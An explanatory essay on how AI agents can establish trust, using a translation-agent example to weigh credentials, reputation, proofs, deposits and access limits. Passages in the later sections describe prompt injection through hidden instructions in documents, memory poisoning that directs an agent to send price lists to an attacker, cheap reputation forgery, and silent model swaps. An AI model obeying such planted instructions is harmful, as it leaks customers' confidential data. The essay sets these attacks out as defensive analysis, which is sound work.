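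The exporter would have to trust the notary and the laboratory. A Web Proof shows that the laboratory's server sent this answer, but the exporter must still rely on the laboratory's claim about which model produced it. A proof of inference could verify that claim. Grigor and colleagues also warn that a host can delay outputs, replay old ones or reveal only those it likes. The host could run the agent five times and deliver whichever answer suits it, with a valid trace.

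*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches into a single proof for a whole run, including evidence that the tool results are authentic. For one run of a coding assistant, the proof took about 100 seconds to generate and 0.28 seconds to check.

### From configuration to conduct

An exporter with perfect proof of which agent it had hired might still get a bad translation. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential for what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. A hidden instruction in the contracts may also mislead the genuine agent. Song explicitly states that his system doesn't prove that outside tools' answers are true, so the proof can be valid even when a legal dictionary gives the wrong term and the agent mistranslates a clause as a result.

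The configuration becomes informative when somebody has tested it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions work on "property cards" that use trusted hardware to certify a model's scores for performance, fairness or safety. A testing body could publish such a score for the measurement of version 4.2, and the exporter could use attestation to confirm that the score belongs to the agent it is talking to. Past ratings could be tied to a version in the same way, so verification would make reputation more useful instead of replacing it.

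Hu and colleagues propose that any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory should trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They think the most serious attempt to bind an agent's identity to its configuration uses zero-knowledge proofs about whole programs. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) takes this approach, which would prove that an agent runs under a certified configuration and an authenticated operator without revealing the code or the settings.

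Taken literally, the rule would destroy nearly every record. The translation agent's memory changes with each job, so it would never have more than one rating. Correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions would also erase the record of 400 jobs. The bureau might put off an urgent security fix to protect its score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this "granularity problem" but don't solve it.

A market could instead discount the record according to what changed. By the Beta formula, 48 good jobs and 2 bad ones give an estimate of 94%. If the market keeps a fifth of that evidence after a model change, the counts fall to 9.6 and 0.4 and the estimate to 88%. A full reset would give 50%. The right fraction also depends on what is being judged. A new model is weak evidence about whether the agent leaks, while a new tool that sends text outside should probably reset the record for confidentiality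 and leave the record for Portuguese unchanged.

Bad records need different treatment, because an operator with poor ratings would welcome a reset and could trigger one by changing a comma. One solution is to keep the complaints on the bureau's record even if the agent's record is reset.

### Limits on access, spending and data

The exporter can also arrange the job to limit the damage a bad agent can do. Hu and colleagues want systems that compare an agent's actions with a declared specification and automatically restrict or stop it when it deviates. Ramil and colleagues want to stop an agent from using a permission it doesn't have, spending more than its budget or acting after its time has run out.

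In the translation job, the most effective limit is on data. The exporter could replace company names and prices with placeholders before sending the contracts and restore them afterwards. If a leak then cost €2,000 instead of €20,000, and restoring the text cost €100 of the €600 gain, the required success rate would fall from 97% to 80%. A newcomer could pass that threshold after four flawless jobs instead of 33. The translator would have less context, though, and might translate a few clauses less well.

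Money is easier to limit. The purchasing agent could have a payment account that holds only €1,400 and releases it when the file arrives. A translation agent that talked the purchasing agent into trying to pay twice would get nothing more.

The exporter also needs to limit what the returned file can affect, since it may contain a hidden instruction. The exporter can open it with a separate program that has no email account and can't access other files. Even if the program followed the instruction, there would be nothing to steal except the translation.

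These limits work because the exporter, or a bank it already trusts, enforces them on its own side. The exporter cannot control what happens to text once it reaches the bureau's server. For that, it needs trusted hardware running software that someone has inspected and that has no other way to send data out. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a monitor detects only the actions that pass through it. Hu and colleagues expect an arms race between agents and systems that try to recognise changes in the agents' behaviour, and say that nobody has yet studied how binding, monitoring and automatic intervention would work together.

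## The case for matching the evidence to what is at stake

The exporter doesn't need trusted hardware to get a product brochure translated. The brochure is public, so the worst outcome is a bad translation. For the contracts, even a certificate and 400 good ratings may be too little. Some researchers therefore doubt that any one of identity, reputation or verification suits every job, and propose that agents demand more evidence as the possible loss grows.

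Hu and Rong (2025) took this more moderate position in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, where they compared six mechanisms and concluded that none is sufficient alone. They later joined Van Kleek in rejecting reputation for language-model agents.

| Mechanism | What it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential about an agent's identity or abilities, usually from an outside issuer | It can be out of date, and the issuer may have been careless |
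| Claim | The agent's own description of itself, such as an Agent Card | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what an agent is or did | It is expensive, and an agent can prove that it faithfully carried out a harmful instruction |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent or its operator loses for proven misconduct | It deters little if cheating pays more than the deposit or nobody can prove the misconduct |
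| Reputation | Ratings and other records of past dealings | It lags behind behaviour, and cheats can forge it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It makes the agent less useful, and the agent can still misuse whatever access it has |

Combining mechanisms can offset some of these weaknesses. A deposit, for example, needs a way to show that someone broke the rules. A participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* argued that a bond without a way to verify work or settle disputes gives too little security for most applications.

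### Tiers of risk

Hu and Rong sort tasks into four tiers by what is at stake. In the lowest, which covers public queries and drafts, an agent's own claims and any credentials are enough. For small, reversible payments, they add signed instructions, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation. High-stakes jobs require attestations, proofs or agreement among several validators, along with a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. Reputation may help rank candidates for these jobs but can't replace a proof. Where lives are at risk, Hu and Rong want all of this plus human approval and limits that nobody can override.

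The contracts would probably count as high-stakes. The bureau would then have to deposit or insure €20,000 for a job that pays €1,400. If fifty copies of its agent were working on such jobs, the total would be €1 million. Hu and Rong acknowledge that large deposits favour rich operators.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed security "proportional to value at risk", for tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. Customers could rely on ratings for low-stakes tasks. For riskier ones, they could have validators with money at stake repeat the work, or ask for a hardware attestation. But when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, they found no working registry for these stronger checks. Customers could therefore find only ratings, even for a medical question.

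### A rule for deciding

Tiers depend on the possible loss, but the exporter also cares about what it stands to gain and how much of a loss it could recover. Let *p* now be the chance that the agent performs well, *g* the exporter's gain if it does, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *R* the amount the exporter can then expect to recover. The exporter should deal if

*p* × *g* ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *R*).

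The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss after recourse. Solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ (*L* − *R*) / (*g* + *L* − *R*).

Without *R*, this is the threshold from the discussion of track records. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, attributes that simpler rule to a 1990 model by Coleman and points out that it makes reputation neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The exporter might entrust a brochure to an unknown agent but refuse to entrust a contract to one with an excellent record. James criticises the rule because it doesn't explain where *p* comes from and omits alternatives to trust such as insurance, monitoring and litigation. Adding *R* accounts for insurance and litigation, and a track record is one source for *p*.

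The three views of what is enough mostly concern different terms of the rule. A track record informs *p*, and an attestation helps to show that the record still applies to the agent now running. An accountable operator raises *R*. Limits on access reduce *L*. (An accountable operator may also raise *p*, because it has a reason to be careful, but the example below ignores this.)

A single trust score that combined all these things would therefore be hard to use. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, combines attestation, past behaviour, reputation among peers and other inputs in one score. But an agent can score highly without cryptographic verification, so customers are meant to consider the missing verification separately.

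### A $20 gain and a $5,000 loss

Suppose the exporter needs to translate a two-page amendment to a contract with an American supplier. Using the translation agent instead of its usual translator would save $20, and a leak would cost the exporter $5,000. If the exporter has no recourse, *p* must be at least 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%.

By the Beta formula, an agent with *n* clean jobs and no bad ones has an estimated *p* of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Putting this into the rule gives

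*n* ≥ (*L* − *R*)/*g* − 1,

so the agent needs 249 clean jobs. If the exporter can identify the operator and expects to recover $4,000 from it, 49 are enough. If the exporter has no recourse but replaces the names and prices with placeholders, so that a leak would cost only $200, the agent needs just nine.

| Situation | Loss after recourse | Lowest acceptable *p* | Clean jobs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
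| Full text, no recourse | $5,000 | 99.6% | 249 |
| Full text, $4,000 of recourse | $1,000 | 98.0% | 49 |
| Redacted text, no recourse | $200 | 90.9% | 9 |

But redaction takes an employee's time. If that time costs $10, the gain is only $10 and the agent needs 19 clean jobs.

Offering recourse also costs the operator money. If its agent leaked 2% of the time and it owed $4,000 for each leak, it would pay an average of $80 per job, four times what the exporter saves. It could afford the promise only if it knew its agent leaked much less often. At one leak in 10,000 jobs, the promise would cost 40 cents per job. An operator's willingness to accept liability is therefore also evidence about *p*, unless the operator never expects to pay.

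*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes building recourse into payments. If a customer risks only the fee, an escrow account would hold it until somebody has checked the work. If the customer must hand over money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter could charge a premium, demand a deposit from the provider and cover specified failures up to a limit.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums only matched expected losses, customers lost 61% less than they would have without cover, but the underwriter became insolvent. Doubling the premiums kept the underwriter solvent, but the share of customers who chose cover fell from 45% to 13% and the reduction in losses shrank to 24%.

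### What could overturn the example

By the same formula, *n* clean jobs justify risking an unrecoverable loss of up to *g* × (*n* + 1), where *g* is the gain per job. At a gain of $20 per job, 249 clean jobs justify risking $5,000. The formula depends on several assumptions.

The jobs must be independent tests. If all 249 were nearly identical documents from one customer, they might count as only 25 independent jobs, which would justify risking $520. Failures can also cluster, because a hidden instruction that fools one agent may fool every agent with the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that on an open network nobody can tell how many agents share a model. Clustered failures would also reduce recourse, since an operator with $100,000 can pay $4,000 each to 25 customers but not to 250.

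The agent must also be the one that did those jobs. If the bureau has since replaced the model and the exporter counts only a fifth of the evidence, the record justifies risking only about $1,000. If the exporter discards all of it, that amount falls to $20.

The ratings must be honest, and customers must be able to notice failures. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of manipulating a reputation on ERC-8004 was at most 5.5 cents. Even if a cheat had to pay that for each of 249 fake jobs, the record would cost less than $14. Even if the ratings are honest, when customers notice only one leak in ten, 249 apparently clean jobs put *p* at about 96% instead of 99.6%, and the exporter should risk no more than about $480.

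The value of recourse depends on how likely it is to pay. An *R* of $4,000 could be a guaranteed payment or an 80% chance of recovering the full $5,000. If the true chance is 40%, *R* is $2,000 and the agent needs 149 clean jobs instead of 49. Hua and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to put a price on harm to privacy, which makes leaks particularly hard to insure.

Finally, redaction lowers *L* only if it hides the supplier and the prices. If a competitor can still guess the supplier from the product descriptions and work out the prices from the payment terms, *L* is back to $5,000, and nine clean jobs are far too few.

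### When authentication alone suffices

Let *p*₀ be the exporter's estimate of *p* when it knows who the operator is but has seen no record for this particular agent. Authentication alone is then enough if

*L* − *R* ≤ *g* × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀).

This can happen in two ways. One is that *R* covers nearly all of *L*. The Beta formula gives an agent with no record a *p*₀ of 1/2, so the exporter can deal if its unrecoverable loss is no more than its gain. In the example, it would have to expect to recover at least $4,980 of the $5,000. A bureau whose terms cap damages at the price of the translation would pay far less than that. A *p*₀ of 1/2 is also generous for an unknown agent. On a network where nine in ten unknown agents were fraudulent, the exporter should risk only about $2 to gain $20.

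Recourse comes closest to covering the whole loss when the exporter risks only money. If it puts the $100 fee for translating a brochure in escrow and gets the fee back when the translation is bad, it has little reason to ask for a track record. It also has little reason to ask for the operator's name, because the refund comes from the escrow account no matter who the operator is. Authentication matters more when the exporter has to recover its loss through a contract or a court.

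Authentication can also be enough when the operator's known standing already puts *p*₀ above the threshold. If the exporter has good reason to believe that the bureau's agents leak less than once in 251 jobs, it can send the amendment to a brand-new agent without any recourse, as long as it confirms that the agent is the bureau's. As with any brand, though, the exporter is relying on the bureau's record, so the bureau must check its new agents as carefully as it checked the old ones.

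If the possible loss is tiny, the exporter may not need authentication. An agent that asks a stranger for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon can usually put up with a wrong answer.

### Harms too rare to estimate

One objection is that nobody knows *p* for the most serious harms. An agent that has a leak on one job in a hundred still has an 8% chance of completing 249 jobs without one. If a leak would cost $5 million and the gain were still $20, the agent would need 249,999 jobs without a leak, and the bureau would probably replace the model long before then. A hostile agent may also build a good record just to cheat on one big job, which Hu and Rong call "reputation milking".

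Hua and colleagues agree that estimating risk is the bottleneck. In their simulation, an underwriter that overlooked every risk set its premiums too low and went far deeper into debt than one that judged risks correctly. So an exporter that can't estimate *p* may not be able to rely on an insurer to estimate it.

Defenders of the graded approach can reply that the exporter should then cap *L* instead of relying on *p*, or refuse the deal. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which outside agents their own agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when to withdraw. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) would build the firmest limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved counterparties, into the agent's payment account, where they hold even if the software directing the agent goes wrong. People would decide the cases that need judgement.

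*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example of a machine-readable policy that combines a cap on each transaction, a maximum of 20 transactions an hour and a minimum trust score for counterparties. Such a policy is easy to enforce. But an agent could still lose up to 20 times the cap in an hour, and the minimum score is the same for a trivial purchase as for one just under the cap. Under the decision rule, the minimum score should rise with the amount.

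In lopsided cases like the $5 million leak, the exporter gives up only $20 by refusing, because it can pay its usual translator instead. The reply is weaker when the gain is also large, as in De Rossi and colleagues' example of a medical diagnosis. A patient who can't get to a doctor may lose a great deal by refusing an agent's help, and limiting the agent's access doesn't make a wrong diagnosis harmless. For such cases, Hu and Rong would add redundant agents and require a person to approve the decision, but that person would still have to guess at *p*.

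## How well a valid identity predicts good behaviour

If the exporter knows who runs an agent but has no record of past behaviour, its estimate of *p* depends on how often parties with a valid identity behave well. There is little direct evidence about AI agents yet, but websites and software publishers have used certificates for decades, and researchers have checked how many holders turned out to be harmful.

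### Websites with a trust seal

From the late 1990s, websites that promised to follow certain privacy rules could pay an organisation such as TRUSTe for a seal to display on their sign-up and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than others. His data on about half a million of the most visited websites came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived there. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware.

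Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who saw the seal should have lowered their estimate of the odds that the site was safe from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

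TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The seal and the tests also covered different things, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The exporter would make a similar mistake if it took a chamber of commerce's certificate as evidence that the bureau is discreet.

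Edelman blames adverse selection, in which the parties with the most to hide are the most eager to get the credential. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than one that everyone already trusts. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and it collected a fee only from those it accepted. It revoked two certificates in ten years. After January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the company settled US government charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly re-checks.

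An example shows how much vetting it takes to overcome adverse selection. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 translation bureaus are dishonest, and that an association offers a seal. Of the honest bureaus, 40% apply. Of the dishonest ones, 80% apply, because they have more trouble finding customers. If the association accepts every applicant, 380 honest and 40 dishonest bureaus get the seal, so 9.5% of the holders are dishonest, compared with 5% of all bureaus. Even if the association accepts all the honest applicants, the seal is evidence of honesty only if the association turns away more than half of the dishonest ones. Turning away three-quarters of them would reduce the dishonest share of holders to 2.6%.

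### Fraudulent websites with valid certificates

The most common kind of TLS certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain. Anyone who registers a domain, including a criminal running a phishing site, can get one in minutes, often for free. PhishLabs, a security company, found that about a quarter of phishing attacks in 2017 used sites with certificates. Domain Name Wire reported about half for 2018. By 2023 nearly all of them did, according to a statement by the Chrome team in Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023). Chrome was dropping its padlock icon, whose meaning only 11% of participants in a Google study had understood correctly.

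Some phishing pages are on hacked websites and use the honest owner's certificate. But for two of the most imitated brands, PhishLabs found that nearly three-quarters of the phishing sites with certificates were on domains the criminals had registered themselves, so someone probably obtained those certificates for the fraud.

Examining a certificate more closely is of limited help in spotting fraud. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, compared 762 Danish phishing domains with 1,260 popular domains and 2,000 that few people visit. They found certificates for 88% of the popular domains, 41% of the little-visited ones and 35% of the phishing ones, though their database probably missed some certificates. They also compared features such as the issuer and the period of validity, but no single feature reliably identified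 the phishing domains. These often resembled honest domains with few visitors, such as a small translation bureau might have.

Companies can pay for a stricter kind of certificate, called Extended Validation, for which the issuer spends days or weeks checking that the company legally exists. Browsers used to show the company's name next to the web address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this affected users' behaviour by hiding the names from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1% who could still see the names. Each group contained millions of people. Users submitted forms on 43.49% of visits without the name and 43.45% with it, and the two groups were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details.

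In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page, sometimes with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned that the code looked strange.

This study suggests why issuers have had little reason to be strict. If customers ignore a verified name, an honest company gains little by paying for one. Chrome stopped showing the names in its address bar later in 2019. The study doesn't show whether companies with strict certificates are honest, and issuers don't promise that they are.

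A researcher has shown that companies registered in different places can hold strict certificates in the same name. An agent could read the name and country every time, but it would still have to know which country was right, so the exporter's agent should compare registration numbers.

### Malware with valid signatures

Software publishers sign their programs much as the studio would sign version 4.2 of the translation agent. Windows checks the signature and shows the user the publisher's name. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) searched antivirus records for malicious programs with correct signatures. It counted a program as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, and found 189 such programs, signed with 111 certificates. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a looser threshold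 and a much larger collection, and found that 11,797 certificates from recognised issuers had been used to sign malware.

| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that had signed malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Stolen key | 72 | 238 |
| Identity of a real company or person | 22 | 184 |
| Shell or invented company | 5 | 114 |
| Other or unknown cause | 12 | 11,261 |
| Revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |

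The rows on causes are hard to compare because the two studies identified causes differently. Kim and colleagues inferred a theft when the same certificate had signed both harmless and malicious programs. Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on the reasons issuers gave for revoking certificates, and could explain fewer than 5% of their cases.

When someone steals a signing key, the company named in the certificate may be honest and unaware of the theft. Kim and colleagues wrote to publishers whose certificates had apparently been stolen. Eight replied, and five of them hadn't known of any abuse. One said that all its developers had had access to the machines with the signing keys.

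Other attackers get a certificate of their own. They can set up a shell company or pose as a real business, preferably one that has never published software and so won't be watching for certificates in its name. They can also buy a certificate, as *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) found by investigating four leading underground vendors.

These attackers don't expect to keep a certificate for long. According to Zhao and colleagues, 84% of the certificates that abusers had obtained under stolen or invented identities were valid for about a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. One-year certificates are the cheapest, and an issuer may revoke a certificate once somebody notices the malware. In one case, the issuer Sectigo revoked two certificates, then gave the same attacker 16 more under fake identities and eventually revoked seven of those.

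Revoking a certificate doesn't always stop the malware either. A signed program with a trusted timestamp can remain valid after its certificate expires, so the issuer has to backdate the revocation to before the first abuse. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) found that issuers sometimes choose the wrong date, which leaves signed malware valid. An agent's own certificate is easier to invalidate, because the agent has to answer a new challenge in each deal and can't do that with an expired certificate. But a signed release of the agent's software could have the same problem as other signed programs.

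These studies count malicious programs with signatures but don't show what share of signed programs are malicious. Kim and colleagues estimate that only one in 67 of the files that Symantec's antivirus software detected had any signature. If signatures were much more common on harmless programs, a signature was still evidence that a program was harmless. But the estimate may be too low, because antivirus products often skip signed files.

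### Honest operators with unreliable agents

The spyware in Edelman's study did what its makers wanted, but an AI agent may harm a customer even when its operator wants it to do a good job, and no background check on the operator will prevent that.

Suppose that 2% of operators are dishonest and always cheat, while the agents of honest operators fail on 5% of jobs. A customer who picks an operator at random has a 6.9% chance of a bad result. A perfect identity check that kept out every dishonest operator would lower this to 5%. The remaining failures come from the agents of honest operators, so the customer would need evidence about the agents to avoid them.

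Some of these failures come from the way agents store information. An agent's model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a job exceeds that limit, the software has to drop or summarise something. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) warns that the safety instructions at the start may be lost. If the bureau has told its agent never to send text to outside services, the agent might obey for the first ten contracts, then lose the instruction and look up a term from the eleventh in an online dictionary. The bureau's certificate would still be valid, and the bureau would have made its promise sincerely.

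Wibowo and Polyzos also expect errors to spread through chains of services that trust each other. The translation agent might turn "within 60 days" into "within 16 days", and the exporter's payment agent might then pay a supplier six weeks early. This could happen even if both agents had correctly checked whom they were dealing with.

### Authenticated agents turned against a counterparty

An outsider can also take over an honest bureau's agent through the text it reads. Language models don't reliably distinguish the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document and submit the document as an ordinary job. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can do this without changing the underlying model.

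The harm may fall on a later customer if the agent keeps notes between jobs. Wibowo and Polyzos describe attacks in which someone plants a false record in an agent's memory, and the agent retrieves it and acts on it during a later task. On Monday, an attacker posing as a customer could plant a note that tells the translation agent to send price lists to a certain address. On Tuesday, the exporter's agent would check the key, the certificate and the grant of authority, find them in order, and hand over its prices. The bureau could prevent this attack by giving each customer a separate memory, and the exporter could make that a condition of the contract.

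Stolen credentials have caused harm on a large scale. Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and spent about ten days copying records, which they searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Cloudflare, which helped draft Web Bot Auth, was one of the victims.

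The attackers used valid tokens for an application that Salesforce's customers had approved, so they didn't need to find a flaw in Salesforce's own software. Their access ended when the companies revoked the tokens. Tokens that work only with a secret key would have been harder to misuse, unless the attackers had also stolen the keys.

### Where identity carries information

A valid identity can be good evidence when the issuer is strict. Edelman also studied BBBOnline, whose privacy seal was open only to members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of the 287 sites with this seal (1%) failed the safety tests, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. The numbers are small, so the difference may be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's estimate of the seal's effect was negative, but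 also not statistically significant. The careful checks were slow, and BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

Abuse of code-signing certificates also varies by issuer. Zhao and colleagues found that Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign accounted for a larger share of abused certificates than of harmless signed software, while Microsoft had a very low rate of abuse. They suggest that Microsoft may be good at preventing abuse, although its certificates also cover a lot of its own software, which would lower the rate anyway. Among the ten largest issuers, the price of a certificate had no significant relationship with the number of abused ones, so charging more is probably a poor substitute for checking applicants.

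In card payments, the party that vets a shop is also liable for it. If the shop fails and can't refund its customers, the bank that processes its card payments usually has to cover the refunds, so the bank has a strong reason to examine the shop before accepting it. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped for serious problems, and each entry stays on it for five years. It is hard to measure how much this helps because there are hardly any unvetted shops to compare with.

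App stores offer an imperfect comparison. Google said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times as much malware among apps from elsewhere on the internet as on Google Play. But Google Play both identifies developers and inspects their apps, so the gap doesn't show how much identification helps by itself. Google also announced that it would require developers to verify their identity even if they distribute apps outside its store, starting in four countries in September 2026. It compared this to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the screening of bags. A fall in malware from outside the store in those countries would be better evidence of the effect of identification alone.

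### When a valid identity is weak evidence

The exporter should give a valid identity little weight if any of the following is true.

- **The issuer checks very little.** It may confirm only that the applicant controls a domain, or take the applicant's word for the rest.
- **Dishonest operators gain more from the credential than honest ones,** and the issuer doesn't reject enough of them to make up for it.
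- **The issuer loses nothing by making a mistake.** It collects a fee for each certificate and accepts no liability to those who rely on it.
- **A bad operator can keep its certificate or easily get another.** Revocation may be slow, or the issuer may not recognise an old applicant under a slightly different name.
- **Somebody else may have the key,** for example because many employees or programs share it.
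- **The named company has little to lose,** as with a shell company that has no assets and no regular customers.
- **The credential covers a different risk.** A certificate of incorporation isn't evidence of good Portuguese or of discretion.
- **The main danger is a mistake.** An honest and solvent operator can still run an agent that forgets its instructions, or one whose model it replaced last night.
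- **The agent reads text from strangers,** especially if it also keeps notes from one customer to the next or can send data out without approval.

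## Whether an agent's past predicts what it will do next

A good record, like a valid certificate, can remain in place after the agent that earned it has changed or been replaced. After 200 successful jobs, the Beta formula gives a 99.5% chance that the next one will go well, but this estimate holds only if the agent now answering behaves like the one that did those jobs. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often this condition fails for language models.

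### Paid models that are not the advertised ones

The bureau may not know which model its own agent runs on. Some companies buy access to a model through a reseller, which forwards their text to the model and passes the answer back. A reseller can save money by sending the text to a cheaper model without telling the customer.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of AI model access that don't document their source. They found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by comparing the answers to a set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5's most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small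 open model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on six services of their own, three honest and three that made substitutions. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real, but they don't show how common substitution is elsewhere. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and a bureau that checked its suppliers' identities would have avoided those 15.

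Passing the test doesn't guarantee good service either. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three resellers matched the real model, yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. An agent's accuracy on a task can therefore fall by more than half even when its model stays the same.

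Small substitutions are much harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that serves a compressed version of a model, which stores numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version picked the right version only about half the time, no better than chance. Compression also did little harm on most benchmarks. For example, Llama 3 70B's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 78.2% to 77.8%. A change like that would hardly affect the agent's record for Portuguese, though Cai and colleagues warn that compression might affect safety.

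Detecting a complete swap has become cheap. When asked to pick a number at random, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to detect swaps in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* Their auditor asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models they studied most closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time, and it cost less than five cents.

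The audit also reacts when the model stays the same but its settings change. Telling DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case triggered the audit at least 99% of the time. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) was more selective. It flagged 78% of model swaps and only 8% of small changes to the randomness of a model's answers, but also 61% of changes to how much the model reasoned.

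This sensitivity is partly an advantage for a reputation system, since a new instruction can matter as much as a new model. A marketplace could ask the translation agent the same five questions every week and compare its answers with last week's. A difference would be a reason to check whether the old ratings still apply, though not evidence of fraud.

### Changes under an unchanged name

A single audit can't show how often a service changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service a short prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 likely changes across 29 of the services.

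About 85% of the services therefore showed no change in that time, which is fairly reassuring for anyone relying on a record a few weeks old. A shift doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because new hardware can also cause one. But the method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, which providers did for 23% of the services on one large gateway.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got around this by using prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts how often it gives each one. They also cite a case of unintended change. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected the faults, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

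Models often change while their names stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies on what they disclose about updates to the models they serve. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report.

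An AI system's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Choosing a dated version doesn't fully solve the problem. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers ran the same experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, eight times each month. GPT-4o's verdicts strongly influenced the preferences of the agents it was judging in May, but had no effect in June. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update. They checked the procedure and the version, but a result of exactly zero in all eight June runs could also come from a fault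 in the set-up.

Drift can also affect one kind of behaviour and leave another unchanged. Between June and August, the fixed model version in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lost half of one measured bias while a related one held steady, and it began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) made a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict output format often broke. The translation agent could become less careful with confidential text while its Portuguese stayed just as good, and an average rating would hide this.

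### Stability from one conversation to the next

An agent's behavior may also vary without any update. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) devised five scores for how well an agent maintains the identity given in its instructions, and applied them in five experiments.

| Score | What it measures | Experiments with a full score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Whether repeated copies state the name and role they were given | 0 of 5 |
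| Continuity | Whether the agent recalls facts from earlier in a conversation | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Whether it gives the same answer when a question is rephrased | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Whether its account of itself and its goals survives a new session | 3 of 5 |
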